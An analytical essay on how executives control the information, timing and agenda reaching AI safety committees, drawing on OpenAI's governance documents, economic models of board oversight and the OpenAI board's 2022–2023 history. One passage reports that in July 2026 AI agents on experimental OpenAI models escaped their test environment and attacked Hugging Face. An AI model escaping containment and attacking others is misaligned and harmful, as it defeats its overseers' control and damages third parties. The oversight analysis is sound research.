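# How management controls the information, timing and agenda of AI safety committees

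## What AI safety committees can block and how they get their information

An AI safety committee is a board committee or review body with the power to delay, stop or set conditions on the training or release of an AI system. Several large developers have one, though they differ a good deal in who sits on it. The members of a board-level committee are typically outsiders with other jobs, who neither train the models nor run the tests. Most of what they know about a model comes from management, meaning the chief executive and other executives, who prepare what the committee sees and whose launch plans it may block. Management knows more than the directors who oversee it, a gap that economists call an information asymmetry and that exists in every company with a board.

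A veto is useful only if the people holding it can tell a dangerous release from a safe one. In an invented example, one proposed release in twenty is dangerous, a safe release brings a benefit of 1, and a dangerous one does harm of 10. A committee that can't tell which is which does best by approving everything, as would happen if it had no veto. The average gain is then 0.45 per release (0.95 of benefit less 0.5 of expected harm). A committee that could spot every dangerous release would block those and gain 0.95. If management's papers let it identify only half of the dangerous ones, the average is 0.70, so half of the possible improvement is lost. If the harm were above 19, the uninformed committee should block every release, though few committees are set up to do that.

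A veto probably works to some extent even when nobody uses it, because executives who expect hard questions will fix problems before the meeting. But this effect depends on executives believing that the committee would otherwise find out about them.

### The powers of OpenAI's committee

OpenAI has the best documented committee of this kind. Its Safety and Security Committee (SSC) began in May 2024 with no veto. Its job was to make recommendations to the full board, and the chief executive, Sam Altman, was a member. Altman left that September, and according to OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024), the SSC would become an independent oversight committee that could, along with the full board, delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair. The other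 members were Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of Quora; Paul Nakasone, a retired US Army general; and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

In the same announcement, OpenAI said the committee would be "briefed by company leadership" on the safety evaluations for major releases and would receive regular reports on technical assessments and on monitoring after release. The committee would also have regular engagement with representatives of the safety and security teams, but OpenAI did not specify how often this would happen or who would pick the representatives.

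Regulators then took up the committee's powers. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, now the OpenAI Foundation, wanted to turn its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public mission in its charter. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities in their states, spent about a year reviewing the plan. On 27 October 2025, the California Attorney General (2025) signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI that covers the SSC in paragraphs 9 to 11.

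Paragraph 9 keeps the SSC inside the nonprofit and outside the company it oversees. It also requires a contract between the two entities that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security in developing and deploying models. Under paragraph 11, the committee can require mitigation measures, including halting a release that the applicable risk thresholds would otherwise permit, so executives can't override a refusal by pointing out that the model passed the company's own tests. The nonprofit must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to this authority. Paragraph 8 requires SSC members and the company's directors to consider only the mission, and not stockholders' financial interests, when they decide safety and security issues. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*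 (2025) describes the same power to halt releases and the same rule about the mission.

On paper this is a strong veto. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, quotes Kolter describing an ability to "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met", which sounds milder than paragraph 11. It is not public whether the committee has ever used the veto. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the panel had halted a release or required changes to one, because its proceedings are confidential. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy nonprofit Encode and a sharp critic of OpenAI, told O'Brien that the commitments could be a really big deal if the board members took them seriously, but could also turn out to be words on paper.

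The committee gained a more technical member in September 2026, when the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and later worked on evaluating frontier models for the US government. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) writes that the AI industry, including OpenAI, is not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. With that background, he can read evaluation reports critically and will notice when a standard test is missing, but this helps only with the reports he receives.

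### What the chair is entitled to see

Paragraph 10 of the memorandum lets Kolter, who is a director of the nonprofit and may not be a director of the company, attend all meetings of the company's board and its committees as an observer. He also receives everything the company regularly shares with that board, plus any additional information it shares with the board about the safety and security of AI and artificial general intelligence.

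Paragraph 10 entitles Kolter only to the information that the company's directors get. If management never gives them a worrying test result, it can also withhold the result from Kolter without breaching the paragraph. Kolter has this right as chair, and no other committee member shares it. Christiano has since become a second non-voting observer on the company's board, but this doesn't obviously change what management tells the board.

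Under paragraph 22 of the memorandum, the California Attorney General's agreement not to object depends on OpenAI not having left out any facts material to his review. The memorandum gives the committee no similar protection, and it doesn't set how far in advance the committee must receive its papers.

The SSC can ask for information that management doesn't volunteer. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for measuring dangerous capabilities and deciding which safeguards a model needs, the committee can "require reports and information" from the company's leadership. Paragraph 13 of the memorandum lets the nonprofit call on the company's employees and research where it reasonably needs them. These rights are broad, arguably broader than those of many boards, but a committee has to suspect that something exists before it can ask for it. A director who hasn't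 heard that a certain test went badly will probably read the summary and move on, despite having the right to demand the full results.

### From a test result to the committee

The *Preparedness Framework* also sets out how a finding moves through the company. The current text dates from 15 April 2025. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the document, now that its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in it. No new version seems to have appeared by mid-November, although OpenAI wrote in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level, the higher of the two danger levels it defines. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, put the company's Astra model at that level for cybersecurity and linked to the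 2025 framework.

Suppose a tester finds that an unreleased model, in a few runs out of many, breaks into a well-defended practice network on its own. OpenAI's framework applies only if the planned deployment has a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold that the company's existing safeguards paperwork doesn't already address. Every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release externally qualifies. Updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) are less clear-cut, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group of OpenAI leaders, decides ambiguous cases.

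Before deployment, every covered model goes through automated tests. Each test has a score, set in advance, that indicates the model may have reached a threshold. Staff compile the results into a Capabilities Report, along with any noteworthy observations that affect how to interpret them. The tester's few successful break-ins could appear in the report as part of an average score or as an observation, or whoever compiles it could take them for a fluke and leave them out.

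The Capabilities Report goes to the SAG, which can conclude that the model has or hasn't crossed the threshold, or ask for deeper research, such as attacks by human experts or an assessment by outside evaluators. The framework calls for a holistic judgement based on all the available evidence, including how robust the tests are, and not on the scores alone. This is reasonable because automated tests are crude, but it means that the conclusion can differ from the scores in either direction, and a reader who sees only the conclusion can't check it.

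If the model needs safeguards, a second document, the Safeguards Report, follows. It should cover how severe harm could occur, how well each safeguard works, the remaining risk, and any notable limitations of the information. The SAG then recommends deployment, requests more evaluation, or finds the safeguards insufficient and proposes alternatives. It will try to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still mitigating the risk.

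The chief executive, or someone he designates, makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk. The executives also appoint the SAG's members, for one-year terms, and its chair. They can decide without the group, which in the framework's terms has no ability to "filibuster".

The SSC comes last in this process, and the framework describes its role in two sentences of an appendix. The committee gets "visibility into processes" and can review decisions and require reports from the executives. The board can reverse a decision or mandate a different course. The framework doesn't require that the committee routinely receive the two reports or the opinion of a SAG member who disagreed. OpenAI does commit to documenting the reports that the SAG receives and the reasoning behind its decisions, so records should exist if the committee asks for them. But by the time the committee is briefed,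 information about the tester's break-ins has passed through a report, a recommendation and an executive decision, and the briefing may barely mention them.

The framework and the memorandum are not quite consistent. An approval right suggests that the company needs the committee's consent before it acts, while the framework, which is six months older, describes a committee reviewing decisions that executives have already made. The contract that paragraph 9 requires may well settle the order, but OpenAI's more recent public accounts don't. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to satisfy Californian and European law, refers readers back to the same appendix for details of how the company governs deployments. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), from 18 November, describes a safety review before a model can move from research to use by employees, and another before public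 release. The company's determinations at each stage "may be reviewed" with the SAG and overseen by the SSC. Because this is a blog post and not a set of formal rules, the word "may" is weak evidence of how the process works, but an outsider can't tell from the post which determinations the committee sees.

*OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, the staff who assessed catastrophic risks from its models. OpenAI disputes this and says the team remains. Whether the team still exists matters to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC) because all the committee's information about a model's dangers starts with someone running a test and recording the result.

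### How Anthropic and Google DeepMind compare

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, divides oversight between its board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and can elect some of its directors. Neither body exists mainly to rule on individual launches. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy that took effect in October 2024, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether a model was safe enough to go ahead. Before proceeding, they had to share their decision with the board and the trust, along with the underlying capability report and internal and external feedback on that report. Anthropic has since revised the policy, so this comparison may not reflect its current rules.

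OpenAI acknowledges in its framework that its two reports parallel Anthropic's. Anthropic had the better delivery rule, because its policy sent the report to the board and the trust with the launch decision, whereas OpenAI's leaves the committee to ask for it. But Anthropic's policy gave the board and the trust no approval right over the decision like the one in paragraph 9, so OpenAI has the stronger veto.

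Google DeepMind, part of Alphabet, relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework listed its Responsibility and Safety Council and its AGI Safety Council among the bodies that could review the response when a model reached a warning threshold. Senior people in the company lead these councils. They work close to the tests and can directly question the people who ran them, so less information should be lost before it reaches the councils. However, the reviewers are less independent because they belong to the same management as the people proposing the release.

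### Five points of control

On any of these routes, the people who prepare a decision can influence it at five points without changing the committee's formal powers.

1. Whether a matter arrives. Some rule or judgement, the review trigger, determines which models, changes and incidents must go to the committee. At OpenAI the doubtful cases are the SAG's to decide, and a model that it considers a minor update may never come before the directors.
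2. How management puts the choice. A committee that hears "approve this or we lose the launch date" may not learn that a release to a small group of trusted users was also possible. A lot depends on the fallback outcome, meaning what happens if the committee refuses.
3. Which evidence goes into the package of test results, assessments and recommendations.
4. How the papers word it. "The model did not reach the threshold" and "the model succeeded in three runs out of forty" could both be accurate accounts of the same test.
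5. When it comes. Directors who get a long report the evening before a launch have the same legal powers as directors who had it for two weeks, and much less chance of finding the problem on page 80.

None of the five requires bad faith. An evaluation can produce thousands of pages of transcripts, and a handful of part-time directors can't read them all, so someone has to choose what they see. In *Organizations* (1958), James March and Herbert Simon described the ordinary version of this, which they called uncertainty absorption. People at one level draw inferences from a body of evidence, then pass on the inferences without the evidence or their doubts. At OpenAI this could happen in the Capabilities Report, the SAG's recommendation and the briefing, even if every author acted honestly.

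In deliberate control, unlike ordinary summarising, someone leaves out or softens a fact because of what the committee might do with it. Both produce a short, confident paper, so they are hard to tell apart from the outside. The pattern over several decisions is better evidence. Ordinary summarising should omit good news about safety roughly as often as bad news. Omissions that keep favouring the launch suggest bias, though not necessarily a deliberate one, since people who want a product to ship may underrate bad news without noticing. Other useful evidence is whether the author knew of the missing fact and how the executives answered when a director asked about it directly. The distinction matters a great deal for blame and for the law, but less for the value of the veto, because the committee approves the same release either way.

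Sometimes executives don't know about a safety problem either. In July 2026 AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models got out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI over this on 16 November. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI claims that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it, days later. The attorney general alleges that in the preceding weeks the company "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. If staff missed the signs, even a fully candid briefing from management would not have alerted the SSC. If someone saw the signs and ignored them, there was something to report. A company spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered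 Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026) that the suit appears to single out OpenAI over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified, and that the company has since published detailed technical and independent reports on the incident and strengthened its safeguards.

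## Why a board can hold authority and still follow management

Executives controlled what boards saw long before AI companies existed. Jensen (1993), in *The Modern Industrial Revolution, Exit, and the Failure of Internal Control Systems*, wrote that in a typical large company the chief executive "almost always determines the agenda and the information given to the board", and that this hampers even very able directors. He was trying to explain why boards reacted so late to failing strategies. General Motors' board removed its chief executive only in 1992, after the company reported losses of $6.5 billion for 1990 and 1991. Jensen's remark is a judgement, as he did not count how many companies let the chief executive set the agenda.

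Jensen blamed bad rules more than bad people, but he also thought directors valued courtesy over frankness. He retold how John Hanley, a retired head of Monsanto, joined a board on condition that he could meet the company's general counsel and outside accountants. At the first board dinner, the chief executive joked that Hanley seemed unsure whether he was there as a director or chief executive. Hanley resigned from the board after a year.

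Jensen recommended that someone other than the chief executive chair the board and share control of the agenda, and that directors have regular contact with executives below the top level. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee already has an outside chair, but he can only add issues to the agenda if he knows about them.

### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a principal holds formal authority, and an agent investigates possible projects and recommends one. One of their examples is a board and its management, so here the committee can be the principal and management the agent.

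At the start the projects look identical to both sides. Some would be bad enough that nobody wants to pick one at random. Each side then spends effort on finding out what the projects are worth. The committee succeeds with probability E and management with probability e, and whoever succeeds learns everything. There are three possible outcomes:

- The committee learns the facts, with probability E. It picks the project it likes best, whatever management recommends.
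- Only management learns the facts, with probability (1 − E)e. Management recommends its own favourite and the committee approves it.
- Neither learns the facts, with probability (1 − E)(1 − e), and nothing goes ahead.

With E = 0.2 and e = 0.9, the committee has formal authority in every case but makes its own choice in 20% of them. It follows management's recommendation in 72%, and nothing happens in the other 8%.

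The share of bad decisions is lower than 72% if both sides sometimes prefer the same project. If they do so 90% of the time, the committee approves something other than its own first choice in 0.72 × 0.1, or about 7%, of cases. If they do so half the time, the figure is 36%.

The chances that the committee (E) and management (e) are informed also depend on how hard each investigates. If the committee's best project is worth B to it, raising E benefits it at a rate of (1 − αe)B. With e at 0.9, that is 0.19B when α is 0.9 and 0.55B when α is 0.5. A committee that trusts management, and so assumes a high α, therefore has little reason to investigate and may not find out if its trust is misplaced. Management's incentive to investigate is proportional to 1 − E, because it gains less from its findings when the committee is likely to overrule it. In this model, heavy scrutiny can leave management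 less informed too.

That last effect may not apply to every kind of safety work. Aghion and Tirole contrast their model with monitoring models, in which both sides know in advance what counts as wrongdoing (embezzlement, for example) and closer checking improves behaviour. Skipping a test that the company's own safety framework requires is wrongdoing of this kind, so a committee that checks for it should cause more of the required tests to be run. But looking for a danger that nobody has described yet takes initiative, and staff who expect only trouble from finding one may look less hard.

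Committee size matters too, because if any one member's discovery informs the whole group, each member can leave the work to the others. Aghion and Tirole show that when several principals split the return, adding more of them can reduce the chance that any of them becomes informed. Members of a safety committee don't split a profit, but busy members could still each assume that someone else has read the appendix.

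Counting a committee's refusals can understate its real authority. Aghion and Tirole warn that such a count has to allow for self-censorship, since an agent who expects a refusal won't make the proposal. A committee that has never blocked a release could therefore be very powerful or entirely passive.

### When an uninformed committee should refuse

In this model, an uninformed committee follows management because Aghion and Tirole assume, in a footnote, that any project management would recommend is at least as good for the committee as no project. Approval therefore carries no risk of loss. The assumption poorly describes the release of a dangerous AI model, which could leave the committee worse off than no release.

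The same footnote covers the case where one of the possible projects would harm the committee, but the committee still can't tell which one. If the evidence is hard, meaning that the committee can verify it once it has it, the committee can refuse to approve anything until management has ruled out the harmful project, even with no knowledge of its own. With soft information, which the committee can't verify, this demand is useless because management can give the same assurance whether or not it is true.

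Safety evidence includes both hard and soft information. Test logs are fairly hard if an outside evaluator can rerun the test. The opinion that testers looked in the right places is soft, and much of any safety case depends on such opinions.

A committee that can't get hard evidence can't tell which releases are dangerous, as in the earlier example where one release in twenty was. It should refuse every release if the average one does more harm than good.

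Gillette, Noe and Rebello (2003), in *Corporate Board Composition, Protocols, and Voting Behavior*, used theory and laboratory experiments to study boards whose outside members hold a veto but lack information. According to a draft of Harris and Raviv's *A Theory of Board Control and Size* (2005), insiders knew how good each project was and wanted all of them accepted, while outsiders knew nothing about the projects and wanted what was best for the owners. The average project lost money. In theory, such a board can settle into vetoing everything or into accepting only the good projects. In the laboratory, it accepted only the good ones in the vast majority of cases. An uninformed veto can evidently work well, probably because insiders who would otherwise get nothing have a reason to help outsiders tell good projects from bad.

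Harris and Raviv note that the experiment did not include projects that are good on average. They suspect that boards would accept all such projects, which would make the outsiders' control worthless. A safety committee that thinks most releases are fine is in this position. Boards in experiments may also behave better than real ones. In *Board structures around the world*, another experimental study, Gillette, Noe and Rebello found that even boards controlled by insiders often chose what was best for the institution over what was best for themselves. Executives with a launch date and a large shareholding may be less willing to do so.

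### Why a tougher committee may hear less

Management can also decide how much to tell the committee. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (Adams and Ferreira, 2007) models this choice for a board that both advises and monitors the chief executive.

1. The chief executive knows something that the board doesn't, and decides whether to disclose it.
2. If she discloses it, the board can give her better advice, which she values.
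3. An informed board also monitors her more closely, and an independent board is a tougher monitor than a friendly one.
4. She weighs the advice against the interference, and may keep quiet if the board is very independent.

The conclusion is that a board friendly to management can be the better one for shareholders, because it monitors less strictly but knows more.

The result can reverse, as in this example with invented numbers. A chief executive gains 3 from a board's advice on a certain finding and loses 10 if the board overrules her. A board that hasn't heard of the finding overrules her 10% of the time. Once it has heard, a friendly board overrules her 30% of the time and a tough board 60%. Telling the friendly board adds 2 to her expected loss, which is less than the advice is worth, so she tells it. Telling the tough board would add 5, so she doesn't. The friendly board therefore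 overrules her three times as often as the tough one.

A committee whose main power is a veto is worse placed to get bad news than either board in the example, because it has little to offer in exchange. If the boards gave no advice, the chief executive wouldn't share bad news even with the friendly one. This holds in the theory generally, and Adams (2009) writes in *Asking Directors About Their Dual Roles* that without the advisory role, the chief executive has no incentive to share information that isn't already public.

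Aghion and Tirole get a similar result in an extension of their model, where management can volunteer information that makes the committee's own investigation easier. Management gains from volunteering only if β, the fraction of its best payoff that it still receives when the committee gets its way, is greater than e. If e is 0.9, the committee's preferred option has to leave management with over 90% of its best payoff. A short delay to a launch might meet that condition, but cancelling the launch would not.

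A board could try to avoid the problem by promising not to use what it learns to evaluate managers, an idea that Harris and Raviv attribute to an earlier paper by Adams and Ferreira. A safety committee could promise that a bad test result won't affect anyone's bonus, but it can't sensibly promise to ignore the result when it votes on the release.

### How much information gets through

Management can tell a board part of what it knows. In Harris and Raviv's model, insiders and outsiders each know something about how large a project should be, and the insiders always want it larger than is best for the owners. When outsiders make the decision, insiders report only a range that contains the truth, and the range gets wider as the conflict of interest grows.

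Suppose management knows how widely a new model can safely be available, on a scale from 0 to 100 with every value equally likely, and always wants 5 points more than the committee would. By Harris and Raviv's formula, the committee can at best learn which of three ranges the answer falls in: 0 to 13, 13 to 47, or 47 to 100. The lowest range is the narrowest because management is more believable when it argues against its own preference. If management wants 20 points more, there are only two ranges, 0 to 10 and 10 to 100. If it wants at least 25 points more, the committee learns nothing from management's report.

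The committee may then do better by letting management choose. Harris and Raviv measure the loss as the square of the error. With a gap of 5, the loss is 25 if management decides and averages about 159 if the committee decides using the three ranges. In their model, outsiders with no information of their own should defer unless the gap exceeds the standard deviation of what management knows, about 29 on this scale. So a committee can know that management's account is biased and incomplete and still be right to let management decide.

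In the published version, Harris and Raviv (2008) conclude that shareholders can sometimes be better off when insiders control the board, which is another reason not to prefer outside control automatically. The 2005 draft adds that outsiders may work harder to inform themselves under insider control, since insiders won't delegate a decision to outsiders who know nothing. Outside control is still better for shareholders when the conflict of interest is especially severe.

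Under the squared loss, a release 10 points too narrow is as bad as one 10 points too wide. This may be reasonable when choosing the size of a factory, but if an overly wide release could cause a catastrophe, the committee should stop deferring to management at a much smaller gap.

### What would make management share more

These models assume that management is free to withhold information, but a company can require disclosure. Anthropic's 2024 policy did this for the capability report. Compulsory disclosure works best, though, for items that can be listed in advance. An odd result from an unplanned test may still reach the committee only if an executive decides to mention it.

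The chief executive also has more reason to disclose a finding if the board might learn of it from other sources. In the example with the tough board, she does better to disclose once the chance of this is above 40%, assuming she loses the board's advice if she hides the finding. The risk of discovery alone gives her no reason to tell a committee that offers no advice, because she is no worse off if it finds out later than if she tells it now. There also has to be a penalty for concealment. If that penalty reduced her payoff by a further 5, she would disclose when the chance of discovery was above 50%.

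A chief executive may also want the committee's advice. Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano know far more about AI safety than most company directors, and an executive who is unsure what a strange test result means might want to ask them. She might also want others to share responsibility if something goes wrong.

The committee can use its veto to get management to disclose results. The chief executive in the example keeps quiet because she gets what she wants 90% of the time that way. If the committee refuses every release for which certain results are missing, she loses the full 10 by staying silent but only 6 by disclosing to the tough board, even without any advice, so she discloses. For this to work, the committee has to know which results to expect, be able to verify them, and be willing to delay a launch when any are missing. Management could still choose the most flattering of several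 results, a problem that models of selective disclosure address.

### Evidence from company boards

Adams tested some of these ideas in 2005 by surveying all 1,796 resident directors and chief executives of Sweden's publicly traded companies. She received 628 replies, from all but 36 of the companies. Directors who said they often advised the chief executive also felt better informed by management and more active in board discussions, while those who saw themselves mainly as monitors felt they participated less. Adams and Ferreira's theory would predict this result, which is a warning for safety committees because their members are there mainly to monitor.

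However, the survey can't show which came first. A chief executive may ask certain directors for advice because they are already well informed. The directors also agreed, on average, that they received sufficient information from management, but a director who doesn't know something is missing would say the same. Swedish law requires the chair and the chief executive to be different people, so Jensen's main remedy was already in place at these companies, but the difference between advisers and monitors remained.

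Evidence from company results also fits the idea that friendly boards hear more from management. Adams cites Schmidt (2008), who found that when companies had a greater need for advice, their takeovers earned higher returns if the board had social ties to the chief executive. But companies choose their directors, and Harris and Raviv caution that some other factor may affect both a board's make-up and the company's profits.

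Duchin, Matsusaka and Ozbas looked more directly at how hard it is to get information about a company, which they estimated from analysts' forecasts. According to Adams, they found that performance fell when companies added outside directors if information about those companies was hard to get. A frontier AI developer is probably such a company, since even its own staff find it hard to say what a new model can do. However, the study measured company performance, and a safety committee exists partly to prevent harm to people outside the company. A committee that delayed a profitable but dangerous release would look like a failure by that measure.

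## Launches and incidents a board learned of afterwards

OpenAI's board of 2022 and 2023 is the best documented case of directors at an AI company learning about important matters too late. Four of its members dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, and several have since testified about what he did and didn't tell them.

The directors say they had no notice of some events and that Altman gave them false information about other matters. Oversight bodies at other companies have received notice too late to change anything. False information is usually the hardest of these problems to detect, because a director who has heard nothing may still ask, but one who has heard that a model passed its review will probably move on to the next item.

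### The ChatGPT launch

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Helen Toner, who had joined the board about a year earlier, said on a podcast in May 2024 that the directors had no advance word of the launch and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter", according to Bloomberg News' *Ex-OpenAI Director Says Board Learned of ChatGPT Launch on Twitter* (2024). The Daily Journal reported that, in video testimony at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, she again said they had found out through social media. Local News Matters (2026) reported a similar remark, that the board "did not know about it beforehand", as referring to the release of GPT-4. This may be a mistake for ChatGPT, since her other accounts concern that earlier launch.

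Toner can't have meant every director, because the board included Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. The outside directors, whose job was to oversee these executives, were the ones who didn't know.

Shivon Zilis, another outside director, supports Toner's account. Zilis, who served from 2020 to 2023, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about a release "without any semblance of board communication", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust*. Zilis is hardly neutral, as she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children, but Toner had given much the same account two years before the trial.

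OpenAI's replies don't deny the basic fact, and the argument is mostly over whether the silence meant anything. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dispute over Altman, told the podcast he was disappointed that Toner "continues to revisit these issues", and pointed to an outside review of the dismissal. According to KTVU's *Live updates*, Altman testified in May 2026, "I was not trying to deceive the Board", and said he felt bad about what he called misunderstandings.

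The best defence of not telling the board about ChatGPT beforehand is that the launch was a modest preview of existing technology. Andrew Mayne, who used to work at OpenAI, has pointed out that outside developers could use the base model behind ChatGPT from March 2022. The Atlantic reported that staff saw the chatbot as a "low-key research preview". If nobody expected it to matter much, an executive could reasonably have left it off the agenda, since boards don't discuss every product demonstration.

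This is a decent answer to a charge of deliberate concealment, but it does less to justify how the board got its information. Whether the directors heard of the product depended on management's guess about how important it would be. That guess was badly wrong, and nobody outside management could correct it. The defence also assumes that risk depends only on the model. A chat window open to anyone reaches many people who would never have written code to use the same model, and a director might have asked what the company planned to do about misuse by them.

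The board's papers from that autumn would help to show whether leaving out ChatGPT was unusual. The omission looks odd if management was briefing directors on smaller things at the time, but it looks more like habit if the board met rarely and talked mainly about funding. Either way, management gave the board no notice, and Toner has not claimed that Altman told the board anything false about this particular launch.

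Tasha McCauley, who had been on the board since 2018, also testified by video deposition. "We had real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us," she said, according to Piedmont Exedra. She described lies, resistance to oversight, and concerns that senior executives had brought to the board. MLex reported that one of that day's witnesses spoke of "a toxic culture of lying". When Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about this accusation, attributing it to McCauley, Altman replied that he was not aware of it in those words. Her reported testimony was about Altman's conduct over several years, not ChatGPT, so it supports Toner on the loss of trust but adds little on the launch.

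### The GPT-4 test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft, its largest investor, had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board (DSB) to review potentially risky models before users got them. In late 2022, Microsoft tested an unreleased version of GPT-4 on Bing users in India without the DSB's approval.

Most of the detail comes from Keach Hagey, a Wall Street Journal reporter who wrote a book about OpenAI. In her account, as relayed by Windows Central, management never told OpenAI's directors the news. One of the independent directors heard about it from an employee after a board meeting that Altman had attended.

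So at least one employee knew, and by Hagey's account Altman did too. His role in the test is less clear. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of Hagey's reporting, says he failed to tell the board about it. *OpenAI #12*, a summary by thezvi, a commentator who thinks Altman deserved to be fired, says he "allowed" Microsoft to launch it. This harsher version makes Altman a participant in bypassing the review, while the milder one only requires that he knew of the test before the meeting and kept quiet.

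Microsoft at first denied that its tests in India had used any OpenAI model. It later told the New York Times that small tests had mixed in results from an early version of GPT-4, and that the DSB had not reviewed the tests beforehand.

Microsoft didn't give the DSB a chance to review the test, and management then didn't tell the directors that the review had been skipped. The second failure was arguably worse for oversight. Directors rely on a body like the DSB to check models for them, and if they aren't told when someone bypasses it, they will keep believing that every model is reviewed. Asking to see the DSB's past decisions wouldn't help them much, because there would be no decision on a test that skipped review.

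Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI until the end of 2024, testified at the trial that the model in the Indian test posed little risk but that the precedent mattered. Her point holds up, because the review is meant to find out whether a model is harmless, and whoever skips it can't be sure. In the earlier invented example, where one release in twenty was dangerous, nineteen out of twenty skipped reviews would do no harm, and each of those would look afterwards like evidence that the review had been unnecessary.

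Small trials of fairly weak models may deserve a lighter rule, since they are an easy way to learn how people use a model, and fully reviewing every one would waste a lot of effort. But that doesn't explain why the directors had to hear about this trial from an employee.

According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the directors in the winter of 2022 that the DSB had approved three somewhat controversial enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. If this is accurate, the board received false information, though Altman did not necessarily lie, since an executive can confuse pending approvals with completed ones. Either way, the directors would have stopped worrying about all three enhancements until a director happened to check.

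Toner also said on the podcast that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes "on multiple occasions", so it was basically impossible for the board to know how well they were working. In her deposition, she said the DSB's procedures became "less slapdash" over time, but she still worried about the body's "fragility".

ChatGPT's launch was public, so the directors were bound to discover it within hours. They learned of the Indian test because an employee happened to mention it, and of the missing approvals because Toner found out. The number of similar events that never came out is unknown, so the known cases are a poor guide to how often a board goes uninformed. They probably overrepresent events that were too public or too widely known inside the company to stay hidden.

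### The dismissal of Altman and the review that followed

Before the directors acted, Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns over Altman's leadership for about a year, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. He collected dozens of examples of what he regarded as lies and other bad conduct, largely backed by screenshots from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors had also been surprised to learn that Altman personally owned the $175 million OpenAI Startup Fund. Altman said the arrangement was temporary and for tax reasons.

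In October 2023 Toner published a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safety record. Altman objected, telling her he was concerned about its content while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Hagey reported, according to thezvi's summary, that Altman then told Sutskever that McCauley thought Toner should leave the board, and that McCauley had said no such thing. If so, this false information was unusually damaging because it was about the directors themselves. Directors can check such a statement by talking to each other, and they seem to have done so here.

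The board dismissed Altman on Friday 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Fortune (2023) reported that over the weekend the company told employees the reason was a "breakdown in communications" and not malfeasance or anything to do with its safety practices. Hundreds of employees signed a letter asking the board to resign, and Microsoft offered to hire Altman, Brockman and anyone else who wanted to leave. By the following Tuesday Altman was chief executive again. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board.

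Toner said the directors took so long to act because Altman could come up with an "innocuous-sounding explanation" for each episode, as quoted by Hetzner (2024) in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*. The four directors concluded that they couldn't believe him only after years of such episodes. Patterns can mislead too, because people tend to see old events in a worse light once they distrust someone, and Sutskever was compiling his list while looking for a way to replace Altman.

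The outcome was bad for later boards because OpenAI's directors fired Altman, the heaviest penalty they had for concealment, and the firing lasted only four days. In the earlier invented example, if a board's penalty holds only one time in five, the chance of discovery needed to make disclosure worthwhile rises from 50% to 83%. Altman did face some consequences, as he lost his board seat and had to go through an outside investigation.

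The law firm WilmerHale carried out that investigation for the new board, and OpenAI published a summary of the findings in March 2024. According to the summary, the old board had acted within its broad discretion, but Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The summary attributed the removal to a breakdown in the relationship and a loss of trust. Two months later, Taylor replied to Toner that the review had concluded that the decision "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", nor on the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors, customers and business partners.

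This conclusion concerns why the directors acted, not whether what Altman told them was accurate. It also conflicts with Toner's account less than Taylor's tone suggests, because Toner too has denied that an advance in the technology frightened the board, and has said that the problem was dishonesty. A director can lose faith in a chief executive for misdescribing the safety process without believing that any product was unsafe. Inaccurate accounts of that process are a serious problem for a safety committee even if the products are safe.

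### What the 2026 verdict decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and later started a competitor, claimed that Altman and Brockman had betrayed a charity. His lawyers used the former directors' complaints mainly to attack Altman's credibility. According to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial*, Altman answered, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson."

On 18 May 2026 a jury of nine took less than two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk said he would appeal.

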